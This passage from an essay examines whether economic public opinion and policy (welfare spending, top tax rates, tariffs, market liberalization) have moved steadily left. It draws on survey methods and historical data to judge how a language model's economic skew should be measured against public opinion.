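A model's economic skew can match the long-run direction of public opinion only if opinion on economic questions has moved steadily one way. Most surveys are badly suited to showing whether it has, because they ask whether the government should do more or less than it does now. The answers depend on what the government is doing at the time as well as on what people want, so they can stay the same even as people's wishes change, and they can shift when only government policy has changed.

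In a hypothetical country, public spending rises from 15% to 25% of national income over forty years. At the start and at the end, half the public wants the government to spend more, so the relative preference is unchanged. People give that answer whenever the level of spending they want is above the current level. If half give it when spending is 15%, the person in the middle wants about 15%. If half still give it when spending is 25%, the person in the middle wants about 25%. The absolute preference has therefore risen by about ten percentage points. If nobody had changed their mind, only the people who already wanted more than 25% would still be asking for more, and their share of the public would be less than half.

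This calculation assumes that people have some amount in mind. Many probably don't, and just feel that schools or hospitals need more money. If half the public would answer "more" at any level of spending, we can't infer anything about absolute preferences from the flat line.

Surveys can avoid this problem by asking about a principle, for example whether it is the government's responsibility to reduce income differences. Such questions don't mention current policy, but it still has some influence on the answers. Someone who wants income differences reduced is judging today's differences, and might stop agreeing if they became small enough.

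### Europe since 1981

In *Policy Ideology in European Mass Publics, 1981–2016*, Caughey, O'Grady and Warshaw (2019) separated the two kinds of economic question. They collected nearly 2.7 million responses from 27 countries to 109 survey questions about domestic policy. No survey had included all of these questions in every country, or even many of them regularly, so they had to combine questions from different years and places into a single scale.

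They did this with item response theory, a method that also lets examiners compare pupils who sat different tests. For a question with two possible replies, the model gives the probability of the more conservative one as

Φ(*βθ* − *α*)

Here *θ* is how conservative the person is, *β* is how sharply the question separates conservatives from others, and *α* is larger when fewer people give the conservative reply. Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. With invented values of *β* = 1 and *α* = 0.5, a person with *θ* = 0 gives the conservative reply 31% of the time and a person with *θ* = 1 gives it 69% of the time. Because a question keeps the same *β* and *α* in every country and year, a change in the replies shows up as a change in *θ*. Caughey and his co-authors estimated the average *θ* of men and women in three age bands in each country, every two years. Where they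 had few surveys, the estimate relies partly on neighbouring years, which probably smooths out some short swings.

They ran the model separately on four sets of questions.

| Series | Questions | Movement of the average European public |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute economic views, from 1981 | 37 | Right in the 1980s, little change from 1990 until the financial crisis, sharply left during and just after it, back to the earlier level by 2016 |
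| Relative economic views, from 1985 | 17 | Left since the mid-1990s |
| Social views, from 1981 | 34 | Left throughout |
| Views on immigration, from 1990 | 21 | Left, but less than on social questions, and apparently stalled in the last decade |

The absolute economic series has no trend that holds across reasonable choices of start and end dates. It moves right from 1981 to 2016, stays roughly level from 1990 to 2016, and moves left if the period ends just after the financial crisis. The social series moves left over all of these periods.

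Europe therefore did the opposite of the invented country. Its relative preferences moved left while its absolute preferences ended up about where they had been in 1990. If *P* stays the same while people increasingly ask for more, *G* must have fallen, or people must believe it has. Caughey and colleagues suggest that governments had cut back the welfare state and the public was reacting. Ageing populations could have had the same effect even without cuts, because keeping the same promises would have cost more.

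Within individual countries, people's views on what the government should be responsible for also differ from their views on whether it should do more than it does now. In Britain, opinion on whether income differences were too large and taxes on the rich too high moved sharply right during the 1990s, while opinion on the government's responsibility for inequality hardly moved. Norwegians, whose government already spends a lot, are to the left of most Europeans on whether the government should provide for the unemployed, but to the right on whether it should spend more on them.

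Support for redistribution also moved in cycles in France, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. The national series begin between 1978 and 1995 and end in 2016 or 2017. They measure the number of people who want more redistribution as a share of those who want either more or less. Opinion swung widely in the Netherlands and Germany and stayed fairly steady in France and Switzerland. Some of the movement was common to several countries, but about half was specific to each country, and the countries shared no lasting trend. Because these series measure relative preferences, they could miss a slow change in absolute preferences, but the absolute series for Europe makes such a change less likely, at least since 1990.

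Defenders of the moral-progress reading can object that 1981 is too late a starting point. Marshall was already lecturing on social rights in 1949, so the major change in economic opinion may have come before anyone ran surveys in many countries at once, as the change in opinion on slavery did. No survey can rule this out. Even if it is true, the leftward skews of today's models do not follow a current trend, because public opinion stopped moving while people still disagreed.

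### Inequality and support for redistribution

The International Social Survey Programme, which has asked people in many countries whether government is responsible for reducing income differences, shows the extent of that disagreement. Hillen and Steiner (2025), in *Rising inequality and public support for redistribution*, pooled its five rounds from 1987 to 2019. Of all respondents, 69% agreed, 16% disagreed and 15% did neither. On a scale from 0 to 4, national averages ran from 1.7 in the United States in 2010 to 3.6 in Russia in 2019. The United States was the only country whose average ever fell below the midpoint.

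Economists have long expected the public to want more redistribution as incomes become more unequal, but earlier research found mixed evidence that it does. Hillen and Steiner thought that most of this research covered too short a period. They compared the change in each country's support for redistribution between two survey rounds with the change in its Gini coefficient, measured after taxes and benefits. Across 71 such comparisons, support tended to rise and fall with inequality. The result held when they accounted for economic growth, migration and general time trends, though it was less certain for the long-established rich democracies alone.

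The effect is modest. A rise in inequality as large as Bulgaria's between 2008 and 2021, 5.5 Gini points, was associated with an increase of about 0.13 in average support. The gap between the lowest and highest national averages is almost fifteen times that increase.

This finding makes it harder to interpret a leftward movement as moral learning. A person may have a settled view of how much inequality is acceptable and support reducing it more strongly when actual inequality exceeds that level. Support would then rise and fall with inequality even if nobody's values changed. Rising support in countries where inequality had stayed level would be better evidence of moral learning.

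The finding doesn't fit a purely self-interested account of redistribution either. Support rose in every income group, and slightly more among the well-off, who would pay for it. They may care about the people who have fallen behind, or they may worry about crime and other effects of inequality on themselves. The first motive is hard to reconcile with Huemer's claim that interests are enough to explain economic opinion, but the second is consistent with it.

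Most of the 35 countries in this research are established liberal democracies, so the research provides little evidence on whether economic opinion meets Huemer's requirement that a moral trend should reach nearly all societies.

### Younger Europeans

When opinion changes over a long period, people who grew up with the old view often keep it, and the average moves as younger people replace them. A leftward economic trend might therefore appear among the young before it appears in the whole public. O'Grady (2022), in *Is ideological polarisation by age group growing in Europe?*, looked for such a trend by applying the same method to six age groups in the same number of countries, with data up to 2018.

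He found that young Europeans were more liberal than their elders on social questions and more opposed to taxes and public spending. This was true in 20 of the 27 countries when comparing people aged 18 to 27 with those aged 68 to 77. Only Denmark showed any evidence that the young wanted more tax and spending than the old. The economic gap in relative preferences opened in the late 1990s and narrowed slightly in the 2010s. The young had once been somewhat more conservative than the old on economic principles, but that difference was small by the end of the period.

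Social opinion changed much as the replacement theory predicts. Each generation started out more liberal than the one before and stayed that way. At ages 18 to 27, people born in the 1960s scored about 0 on social conservatism and people born in the 1970s scored −0.53, measured in standard deviations across groups and years. The average score for people aged 68 to 77 also fell, by about 1.3 standard deviations between the early 1980s and the late 2010s.

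Self-interest could explain part of the economic gap, because older people draw the pensions and use most of the health care that younger people's taxes pay for. Education was the only kind of spending on which the young were less conservative than the old, and it benefits the young. But majorities of both groups wanted higher spending on pensions, so neither group was considering only its own interests.

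None of this is a forecast, and a recession or a housing shortage could still move young Europeans to the left. O'Grady found little evidence that generations drift steadily left or right as they age, and he attributes the changing gaps partly to events that affected everyone. But his figures do rule out, up to 2018, a rising generation of European socialists whose views the models might have picked up early.

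### Policy mood in the United States

American surveys go back further. In 1991 the political scientist James Stimson published a measure he called policy mood, which summarizes how much the public wants the government to do more, spend more and tax more. Stimson's *Data* gives estimates for every year from 1952 to 2024. By 2010 the underlying collection held 364 questions that pollsters had asked a total of 7,693 times.

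Like the European researchers, Stimson had to join up questions that pollsters asked in different years. He did this with ratios. Suppose that support on one question rises from 50% in 1970 to 55% in 1980, and that support on another falls from 60% in 1980 to 54% in 1990. Dividing the later figure by the earlier one gives 1.10 for the first question and 0.90 for the second. Multiplying these ratios gives 0.99, so opinion in 1990 was almost back at its 1970 level, although no pollster asked the same question in both years. The real calculation uses many questions at once and gives more weight to those that move with the rest.

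Reason (2019) lists the lowest policy mood scores as 49.88 in 1952 and 51.21 in 1980, with lower scores being more conservative. According to the Comparative Agendas Project's *Policy Mood Dataset Updated* (2019), the 2018 score was the most liberal up to then, but only slightly above the previous high in 1961. Measuring from 1952 to 2018 therefore gives a substantial move to the left, while measuring from 1961 gives almost none.

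The lows came under Democratic presidents, and the highs came during or just after Republican presidencies. In 1952 Democrats had held the presidency for almost twenty years, and in 1980 Jimmy Carter was finishing his term. The high of 1961 came right after Dwight Eisenhower's eight years in office, and that of 2018 came during Donald Trump's first term. *Where Trump does — and doesn’t — have a mandate* (Fleisher, 2025) quotes Stimson's conclusion that American opinion trends neither left nor right and instead cycles against the party in power.

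### Issues that cycle and issues that trend

Christopher Wlezien, another political scientist, had offered an explanation in 1995. In his thermostatic model, the public asks for the difference between what it wants and what it gets, or *P* − *G* in the notation above. When the government does more, people ask for less, just as they would turn down the heating in a room that is too warm.

*Beyond the Thermostat* (Coggins, Stimson and colleagues, 2018) shows how this produces a cycle even if nobody changes their mind. In its example, voters are spread along a scale from 0 on the left to 100 on the right. Democratic governments set policy at 30 and Republican governments set it at 70. A third of voters want policy at 30 or further left, a third want it between 30 and 70, and a third want it at 70 or further right.

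Under a Democratic president, only the voters on the left want the government to do more, so a pollster finds 33% support. When a Republican takes over, the voters in the middle find policy too far to the right and also want the government to do more. Support jumps to 67%, then returns to 33% under the next Democrat. Real policy changes more slowly and some people are content with it, so the actual swings are smaller and smoother.

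Wlezien's model seems to require voters who keep track of policy, and most people don't. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that voters infer what they need from just two facts, which party holds the White House and that Democrats generally favour more government. For example, people saw Barack Obama's 2010 health reform as decidedly liberal, even though its central requirement, that individuals buy insurance, came from the conservative Heritage Foundation. The plan also resembled one that the Republican Mitt Romney had introduced in Massachusetts.

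If voters behave this way, the thermostat should operate only on issues that regularly divide the parties. To test this, Coggins and her co-authors split the overall mood into 66 series. For each series, they took the yearly change in liberal opinion and reversed its sign in years with a Republican president. A negative average means that opinion tends to move away from the president's party.

| Issue | Average yearly movement, in points | Clearly different from zero? |
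|---|---|---|
| Social welfare | −0.80 | Yes |
| Taxation | −0.69 | Yes |
| Regulation of business | −0.41 | Yes |
| Government spending | −0.14 | No |
| Social Security | −0.08 | No |
| Trade unions | +0.05 | No |

Opinion on taxation moves away from the president's party at a rate of about five and a half points over an eight-year presidency. Coggins and colleagues tested 21 strongly partisan series, of which 20 had a negative average, and about half of those 20 were statistically significant. They sorted the issues into types by their own judgement and describe the results as illustrations of a pattern more than formal tests.

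Unlike economic opinion, opinion on equal rights for black people, women and gay people became more liberal under presidents of both parties, by roughly four to seven points a decade. Atkinson and colleagues call these "cultural shift" issues and attribute the change to social movements, to individuals who changed their minds, and to younger generations who grew up with the new norms.

In the General Social Survey, support for government action on income differences rose by six points between 1978 and 2024. An issue that moved at the pace of the equality series would have gained between 18 and 32 points over the same period. The two measures are not on identical scales, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

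### What a cycle can hide

Stimson's conclusion that opinion doesn't trend holds for relative preferences, but absolute preferences could still have moved a long way. If every voter and both parties in the model with parties at 30 and 70 move ten points to the left, extending the scale if necessary, Democrats govern at 20 and Republicans at 60. A pollster still finds 33% support for more government under the Democrats and 67% under the Republicans. If American government has grown over the decades while public support for more government has kept cycling around the same level, then the amount of government people want has probably grown too.

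The test for thermostatic response can't detect such a shift either. Suppose opinion drifted left by a steady half a point a year in addition to its cycle. The drift would add half a point in each Democratic year and, because of the reversed sign, subtract half a point in each Republican year. With equal numbers of each, these effects would cancel out in the average. For a time, opinion on racial equality both reacted to the party in power and moved left overall.

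Still, asking whether the government is doing too much or too little can reveal a trend if the public's wishes change faster than policy does. Many questions in the equality series take this form, and their answers still show a trend. People kept wanting the government to do more on civil rights even as it did more, but this didn't happen with taxes and welfare. Economic opinion may have kept up with the growth of government, but it hasn't moved faster, as one would expect if the public had driven that growth.

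Social Security, the federal pension programme, is the best American candidate for a completed change in economic opinion. Republicans once opposed it, but after Congress passed it and it became extremely popular, they stopped opposing it outright and even claimed that they would protect it better. The cycle disappeared once the parties were no longer on opposite sides. This resembles what happened to votes for women, and it supports the moral-progress reading for one of Marshall's social rights. But the programme became popular after millions of people had begun to rely on it, so habit and self-interest could explain its acceptance as well as moral insight could.

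### The thermostat after 2020

The thermostat model predicts that opinion should have moved right while Joe Biden was president. In January 2025 Stimson told Fleisher that he expected to find a sharp drop in liberal mood once he had the complete data. That drop apparently did not come, as the political scientist Michael Tesler reports in *Americans are in an unusually liberal fiscal policy mood* (2025). Stimson's measure of liberal mood stayed historically high throughout Biden's presidency, despite a large increase in federal spending and the inflation that followed. In the 2024 American National Election Study, an academic survey of voters, support for more government services was the strongest since the question first appeared in 1982.

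Tesler's explanation is that Republicans attacked Biden mainly over immigration and other cultural issues and left his more popular economic measures alone. Opinion on immigration did move right in those years, as the thermostatic model predicts. But support for the government's role in health care, which had fallen under Obama and recovered when Trump tried to repeal Obama's reform, kept rising under Biden.

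The Pew Research Center found that 38% of Americans favoured a bigger government in 2014, 52% in 2020 and 46% in 2024, which looks like an ordinary cycle rather than a lasting move in one direction. The Pew question is about the size of government in general, while the election study's is about services, and a person can want smaller government in the abstract but more help with medical bills. A language model could give the same pair of answers, so a researcher could report a left or a right skew depending on which question they chose.

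So far, mood has failed to fall back under only one Democratic president, and a single presidency is too short to establish a direction. If mood rises under Republicans and then does not fall back under several Democrats, the American series will start to look like the trend that Huemer assumed in 2019.

Trade is a recent example of the thermostat moving opinion towards the market. According to Good Authority, about 60% of Americans saw trade as an opportunity for economic growth in 2024, and 81% did in 2025, after Trump returned to office. Support also rose in his first term. Republicans and Democrats both became more favourable, possibly for different reasons, since Republicans may have trusted Trump to handle trade better than Biden had.

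### Measuring a skew against a cycle

When public opinion cycles, a model's skew relative to the public can switch between left and right even if its answers stay the same. Against Pew's figures, a model that preferred a bigger government in 45% of repeated runs would be seven points to the left of the American public in 2014, seven points to the right in 2020 and one point to the right in 2024. A study of this model would report a left-wing or right-wing bias depending on whether it used only the 2014 survey or only the 2020 one.

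This is less of a problem for equality issues, where public opinion moves in one direction. An older survey therefore makes a liberal model look further ahead of the public than it is, but the measured direction of its skew is usually still correct.

For taxes, welfare and regulation, a fair comparison would average the public's answers over at least one full cycle, with both parties in power. It would also pair a relative question with an absolute one. "Should the government spend more on the unemployed?" has no fixed meaning for a model trained on text from many countries and decades, because it is unclear which government's spending is the baseline. Norwegians and Hungarians can answer it differently while agreeing about how much support an unemployed person should get.

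Liu and colleagues found that models resemble the latest wave of the World Values Survey. Because opinion on redistribution moves in cycles, the resemblance on that issue may mean only that a model reflects public opinion at one point in the cycle. A model trained on text from ten years earlier might have leaned the other way.

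## Whether economic policy has moved in one direction

Public opinion on taxes and welfare has mostly moved in cycles since surveys began, but governments now spend and regulate far more than they did in 1900. If the models' economic lean follows any historical trend, it may be this growth in government. If the extended version of Huemer's argument is right, public provision should grow under governments of different parties, cuts should not last, and countries with very different histories should adopt similar guarantees. Social spending has roughly followed this pattern. But top tax rates rose and then fell, and governments in most of the world opened their markets in the last decades of the twentieth century.

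### Social spending

Social spending includes pensions, health care, unemployment benefits and support for families. In *Growing Public* (2004), the economic historian Peter Lindert estimated it for rich countries as far back as 1880. The OECD's *Social Expenditure Database* covers the organisation's 38 members, most of them rich democracies, since 1980. Our World in Data's *Data update* explains that these two sources can be combined with an older OECD series, which falls between them, to form a single series from 1880 to 2024.

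In 1880 the typical rich country spent less than 1% of national income on these programmes, and in 1930 less than 2%. The share reached about 10% in 1960 and about 20% in 1980, then grew more slowly. According to Healthcare Business International's *Covid led to massive boost in social spending*, the OECD average rose from around 20% in 2019 to around 23% in 2020. More than 80% of that rise came from extra spending, and the rest from the fall in national income during the pandemic.

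Average spending was flat from 1980 to 2019 partly because the OECD admitted countries that spend little, such as Mexico and Chile. Many of the older members spend well above the average. In the OECD's preliminary figures for 2024, Austria spent 31.6% of national income, Denmark 26.4% and Sweden 26.1%. This measure shows the longest steady movement to the left of any measure of economic policy, and the movement is clear from any start date before about 1980.

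### Taxes on the rich

Governments did not pay for this growth with ever higher taxes on the rich. In *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage collected the top income and inheritance tax rates in 20 countries, mostly in North America and Western Europe, from 1800 to 2013. The rates started very low, rose sharply, and then fell.

Top income-tax rates began to rise in 1914. No country's top rate had exceeded 10% before then, Scheve explained in Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs* (2016). Countries that raised mass armies in the First World War increased their top rates to more than 70%, and some exceeded 90% in the Second. Michigan Radio quotes figures from Scheve's earlier work with a co-author, which show the top American rate rising from 7% to 77% during the First World War and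 the French rate from 2% in 1915 to 50% in 1919. The American rate was 91% for most of the 1950s, 28% in 1988 and 37% in 2026. Canada abolished its inheritance tax in 1971, and Sweden did so in 2004.

Over the same century, average tax revenue in the 20 countries grew from 9% of national income in 1900 to 20% in 1950 and 43% by the end. That share more than doubled after 1950 while top tax rates fell, so ordinary taxpayers must have paid for much of the increase, through payroll and sales taxes as well as income tax. Whether policy moved left after 1950 therefore depends on whether one judges by the size of the welfare state, which grew steadily, or by taxes on the rich, which fell.

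In *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage (2015) tested two common explanations for high taxes on the rich: that the poor outnumber the rich in a democracy, and that voters react to inequality. They found little support for either. Giving ordinary people the vote did not by itself produce high rates. They argue instead that the rich pay more when the public believes the state has favoured them. Wartime governments conscripted workers but not capital, and its owners also profited from wartime demand, so taxing them heavily seemed to restore equal treatment. They quote David Lloyd George, Britain's finance minister in 1914, who expected that men unable to volunteer would not grudge "a fair share of their possessions" while millions risked their lives. The argument became less persuasive after the era of mass armies ended.

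*The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* presents evidence that countries raised taxes on the rich much less if the war had badly damaged their factories and other capital, because they needed capital to rebuild.

This history counts against the idea that voters' self-interest is enough to explain redistribution, because top tax rates should then have climbed as the vote spread. It gives only limited support to the moral-progress reading. Beliefs about fairness mattered, but rates could rise or fall without people learning anything new about fairness. People could apply the same principle of equal treatment in 1918 and in 1988 and reach different tax rates, because in 1918 millions of conscripts had just made a sacrifice that the rich had not matched.

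### Tariffs, finance and state ownership

Alesina, Furceri and colleagues (2020), in *Structural Reforms and Elections*, measured market liberalization in 90 countries from 1973 to 2014. They read laws, regulations and reports by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and scored each country every year from 0 (most restricted) to 1 (most liberal) in several areas. For trade, the score depends on the average tariff. The highest in the data was about 110%, so the scale amounts to:

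*trade score* = 1 − (*average tariff in %* ÷ 110)

A country that cuts its average tariff from 55% to 11% moves from 0.5 to 0.9.

The dataset contains nearly three times as many changes that liberalized the rules (1,772) as changes that tightened them (620). Governments freed trade mainly in the 1970s and 1980s, banking and capital flows in the early 1990s, and telecommunications and electricity in the late 1990s. Liberalization was strongest in Europe and modest in the Middle East, Central Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Some countries moved in the opposite direction. Thailand raised tariffs after its crisis in the late 1990s, Argentina restricted foreign payments and capital flows in the early 2000s, and Jordan reversed the privatization of its electricity sector in 2011.

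Liberalization has since slowed, though the researchers give different dates for the slowdown. In the 2020 paper they say the pace declined after the 2008 financial crisis. In *Navigating the treacherous political economy of structural reform* (2024), Furceri, Ostry and colleagues say it has slowed "since the 1990s", and that some of the slowdown is unsurprising because governments had already removed so many barriers.

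State ownership rose and fell over a longer period. Britain nationalized its coal mines in 1947 and its railways in 1948, then sold its telephone company in 1984 and its gas company in 1986. France nationalized most of its large banks in 1982 and began selling them later that decade. In the dataset, state ownership is one component of the telecommunications and electricity scores, and privatization is one component of the finance score, so state ownership has no score of its own.

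Market reforms sometimes added rules. Alesina and colleagues give a country a higher score for creating an independent telecommunications regulator and for supervising its banks more strictly. A government that sells its telephone monopoly and hires several hundred officials to oversee the new competitors therefore counts as liberalizing. Anyone who measures leftward movement by the number of regulations will count the same reform as a move to the left.

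This record supports Lindsey's claim that history was moving towards markets more than opinion surveys do. But governments often liberalized without much support from voters. Liberalization was more frequent and larger in scale when the economy was weak, which suggests that a crisis frequently forced the decision. A major reform in an election year reduced the governing party's vote by about 2.7 percentage points, while reforms earlier in the term did not clearly reduce it. On average the economy was about 1% larger five years after a major reform, but the gain came slowly, and the government responsible might be out of office by then.

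### Rules on work, safety and the environment

Labour law is the clearest exception to the liberalizing trend. Alesina and colleagues scored how hard it is to dismiss a permanent employee, based on the procedure an employer must follow, the severance pay, and the grounds the law accepts. They found no general movement towards deregulation and some tightening in recent years. Rich and poor countries did not differ systematically, although rich countries had freer markets in the other areas.

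Safety and environmental rules have mostly become stricter. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 limited children's hours in textile mills and appointed inspectors to enforce the limits. In 1970 the United States passed a national workplace-safety law and a much stronger Clean Air Act, and a Republican president, Richard Nixon, signed both. The European Union began charging large polluters for carbon emissions in 2005. An OECD index of how strict environmental policies are rose substantially from 1990 to 2020.

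This part of the record fits Huemer's standard well, because parties of both left and right contributed to it and few countries have gone back to unregulated factories. But an obvious alternative explanation is that industry created new hazards, scientists learned to measure them, and richer voters could afford to avoid them. Reversals also remain possible. In 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed withdrawing its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, on which many federal climate rules depended.

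### A large welfare state with free markets

A country can have both a large welfare state and free markets. In 1970, rich countries with higher taxes had, on average, less economic freedom in other respects. *Hayekian Welfare States* (Bergh 2020) shows that this pattern had disappeared by 2000. In the 1980s and 1990s, several countries with large public sectors freed their markets without shrinking their welfare states much.

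Bergh measures economic freedom with an index published by the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank that favours free markets. The Fraser Institute's *Economic Freedom of the World* (2025) rates up to 165 jurisdictions, with data from 1970 onwards, in five areas:

- size of government, which covers public consumption, transfers, state enterprises and top tax rates;
- the legal system and property rights;
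- sound money, meaning low and stable inflation;
- freedom to trade internationally;
- regulation of credit, labour and business.

Each area has a score from 0 to 10, and the overall score is their average. Higher welfare spending lowers the score by definition, so one cannot use the overall score to discover whether welfare states and free markets conflict. Bergh separates the size of government from the other four areas for this reason. In his figures for 2015, Sweden scored only 3.4 on size of government but averaged 8.4 on the rest:

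(3.4 + 4 × 8.4) ÷ 5 = 7.4

The United Kingdom scored 6.1 and 8.5, which gives 8.0. Sweden was therefore about 0.6 points behind, almost entirely because of its taxes and spending. The two countries were almost equal in the other areas.

Since the 1970s, Sweden has moved a long way towards markets, while its welfare state has grown and then returned to about its 1980 size. In the 1970s the government subsidized uncompetitive industries, managed household demand and set very high marginal taxes. In 1993, after a banking and currency crisis, the budget deficit reached 13% of national income. Governments of both left and right then introduced reforms. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of Economic Freedom* (2026), a separate index from a conservative American think tank, gives Sweden 77.8 out of 100, up 16.4 points since 1995. Social spending was roughly a quarter of national income in 1980,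 passed 30% during the crisis, and was 26.1% in 2024.

Bergh's main example is the 1994 pension reform, which was agreed by five parties representing about 85% of voters. The old system promised set benefits and required the government to predict births, wages and employment accurately. The new one ties benefits to contributions and lets people choose when to retire, with a smaller pension if they stop early. It is still a large public programme, but officials need to know much less to run it. Bergh calls this kind of state "Hayekian" after Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that planners can never gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. Unemployment benefit costs a lot, but officials need little of this knowledge to pay it. They rarely have the knowledge to choose which start-ups deserve public money, even though supporting start-ups costs less.

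Bergh thinks the combination depends on capable officials and on citizens who trust one another, so it may be hard to copy. It may not last in Sweden either. Bergh and Erlingsson had described the years from 1980 to 2000 as "liberalisation without retrenchment", but they reversed the phrase for the title of a later article, *Retrenchment Without Liberalisation* (2025). Denmark has the combination too, with social spending of 26.4% and seventh place among 165 jurisdictions in the Fraser Institute's 2026 ranking.

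### China, India and the former communist states

The largest market reforms took place outside the rich democracies. From 1978 the Chinese government let farming households sell part of their produce for themselves, then opened coastal zones to foreign investors and allowed private firms to grow. After India ran short of foreign currency in 1991, it abolished most of the licences that firms had needed to expand and began cutting tariffs. Its average tariff fell from about 80% in 1990 to less than 15% by the late 2000s, which would raise a country's score on the trade scale from about 0.27 to more than 0.86. Poland freed most prices in January 1990. Russia did the same two years later, then rapidly sold state companies.

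As with opinion, where a country's economic policy stands can differ from the direction it has moved. India, China and Russia have moved a long way from very heavy state control, but they remain less market-oriented than most countries. India was 88th in the Fraser ranking of economic freedom, China 110th and Russia 143rd, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE among Arab world’s most economically free economies, says new report* (2026).

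Public support for the reforms was also uneven. Alesina and colleagues cite a 1994 study that found voters punished almost every reforming government in the former communist states. In China, people could not vote on the reforms.

Cash payments to poor households then spread through many of the countries that had opened their markets. In 1997 Mexico began paying poor mothers whose children attended school and health clinics. South Africa introduced a child grant in 1998, and Brazil combined several schemes into Bolsa Família in 2003. China extended its minimum-income programme from the cities to the countryside in 2007. Countries with very different histories thus adopted similar payments within about a decade, which is close to what the moral-progress reading predicts.

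But some of these guarantees replaced older ones. Before the reforms, Chinese communes and state firms had provided health care, housing and pensions, although often at a low standard. A rise in government transfers after they stopped does not show that China as a whole had become more generous. Governments also copied programmes that seemed to work elsewhere, so their decisions were not independent, as Hopster argued about liberalization in general.

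### The return of tariffs and industrial policy

Since about 2018 several governments have moved away from free markets again. President Trump raised tariffs on steel and on many Chinese goods in his first term, and President Biden kept most of them. In 2022 Congress approved large subsidies for semiconductor factories and clean energy. In 2024 Furceri and colleagues noted that some observers thought both the Trump and Biden administrations had abandoned free-market policies for more government intervention. In April 2025 Trump announced a minimum tariff of 10% on imports from nearly every country, and that August the federal government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel.

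The global index also shows a setback. Economic freedom rose after 2000, but the fall after the pandemic erased nearly a decade of progress, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Economic Freedom of the World* (2025). The 2026 edition, which uses 2024 data, has a global average of 6.62, and every area except international trade was still below its 2019 level. The trade figure predates the 2025 tariffs. The only figure so far for 2025 is a preliminary estimate that the United States' score fell by 0.12 points, which the index's compilers blame on trade restrictions, weaker property rights and a larger government.

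It is doubtful whether all this is a move to the left. Tariffs restrict markets, so they reverse market liberalization. But the president who imposed them also cut taxes, and tariffs raise prices for everyone, including poor shoppers. Most models in the study by Fulay and colleagues opposed higher tariffs, a position closer to the policy of the 1990s than to that of 2025.

### Ageing, income and war

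Spending can rise a long way without any change in what people think the state owes its citizens. Pensions are the largest item, at 7.7% of national income on average in the OECD, and simple arithmetic links their cost to the age of the population:

*pension share* = (*pensioners* ÷ *population*) × (*average pension* ÷ *income per person*)

Pension spending can rise as a share of national income without pensions becoming more generous. If the average pension is 40% of income per person, pensions cost 4.8% of national income when pensioners are 12% of the population and 8% when they are 20%. A rise in the average pension relative to incomes, or new groups gaining a right to support, would be better evidence that values had changed.

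Rising income has a similar effect. The German economist Adolph Wagner predicted in the nineteenth century that public spending would grow faster than national income as countries industrialized. People in richer societies want more health care and schooling, and their governments can collect taxes more easily. A government in 1880 could not have raised 40% of national income from peasants who kept no accounts, even if its voters had thought it just. A government with access to payroll records and banks can collect much of the money before people are paid.

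Wars and other emergencies add to spending too. Some scholars describe a ratchet, in which each world war left government permanently larger. Scheve and Stasavage find that governments after 1945 justified spending, including veterans' benefits, with the same appeal to shared sacrifice that had justified taxing the rich. But top tax rates did not stay high. People came to depend on their pensions and health services and could vote to protect them, while few voters lost anything obvious when the top rate fell.

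### Polanyi's double movement

The economic historian Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that governments deliberately created the free markets of the nineteenth century by removing older limits on the sale of land and labour. Treating people's work as a commodity then exposed them to hunger and sudden unemployment, he wrote, and society responded with factory laws, trade unions, social insurance and tariffs. He called this growth of both markets and protection a "double movement".

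Polanyi noticed that governments with very different beliefs passed similar protective laws at about the same stage of industrialization. Conservative Germany introduced workers' insurance in the 1880s, and Liberal Britain followed in the years before 1914. He concluded that they were responding to a common problem rather than a common doctrine. On his account, market liberalization and social protection interact as parts of one process, and a historian who follows only one of them will mistakenly see policy moving in a single direction.

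The later evidence for Polanyi's theory is mixed. The economist Dani Rodrik found in 1998 that countries more exposed to trade tend to have larger governments, perhaps because voters want insurance against foreign shocks. China's minimum-income programme also grew after state firms had laid off millions of workers. But Sweden built its welfare state before it freed its markets, so the welfare state may have made liberalization acceptable rather than resulted from it. Furceri and colleagues also cite research finding that redistribution shrank after countries opened to foreign finance, even though inequality had risen, which is the opposite of what Polanyi's theory would lead one to expect.

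If Polanyi is right, the need for protection grew along with social spending, so the rise in spending is weaker evidence of moral learning. That doesn't make the welfare state unjust.

### How the choice of instrument and date changes the answer

In the table, tariffs count as left only in the narrow sense that they restrict markets.

| Instrument | Before about 1980 | About 1980 to 2008 | Since 2008 |
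|---|---|---|---|
| Social spending | Left: under 1% of national income in 1880, about 20% in 1980 | Left, but more slowly | Little lasting change before 2020, then a jump in the pandemic |
| Top income-tax rates | Sharply left from 1914 to 1945, then right | Right | No return to mid-century rates |
| State ownership | Left, especially after 1945 | Right | Mostly stable, with some new state stakes |
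| Tariffs | Right after 1945 | Right | Left in the United States from 2018 |
| Financial rules | Left in the 1930s and 1940s | Right, fastest in the early 1990s | Slightly left in some countries |
| Telecommunications and electricity | Mostly state monopolies | Right, fastest in the late 1990s | Right, but more slowly |
| Employment protection | Left in some countries, such as Portugal | No general trend | Slightly left |
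| Safety and environmental rules | Left | Left | Mostly left, with recent reversals |

Whether economic policy has moved left or right depends on the starting year and the policy measured. Social spending and safety rules have moved left since 1900. Top tax rates have also moved left since 1900, because even today's rates are several times higher than those before 1914, but they have moved right since 1950. Policy on state ownership, finance and telecommunications has moved right since 1980, as did tariff policy until 2018. Since 2019, policy has turned modestly away from markets. Averaging these measures doesn't settle the overall direction, because the result depends on how much weight a percentage point of pension spending gets against a percentage point of tariff.

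A fair comparison between a model's views and the direction of policy therefore takes one policy at a time. A chatbot that supports generous health care and free trade would match the direction policy took on both for most of the time since 1945. If it also supported a top tax rate of 70%, it would be favoring a policy that many rich countries tried and then abandoned.

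## Where the models' economic answers come from

A model may give a left-wing answer on taxes or welfare because it repeats the views of the people who wrote its training text or rated its answers, because it follows its developer's instructions, or because it reflects research that happens to favour government intervention. To tell these explanations apart, researchers can look at which groups' views its answers resemble, how the answers vary between languages, when the lean appears in training, and what mistakes the model makes about economic facts.

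### Whose answers the models resemble

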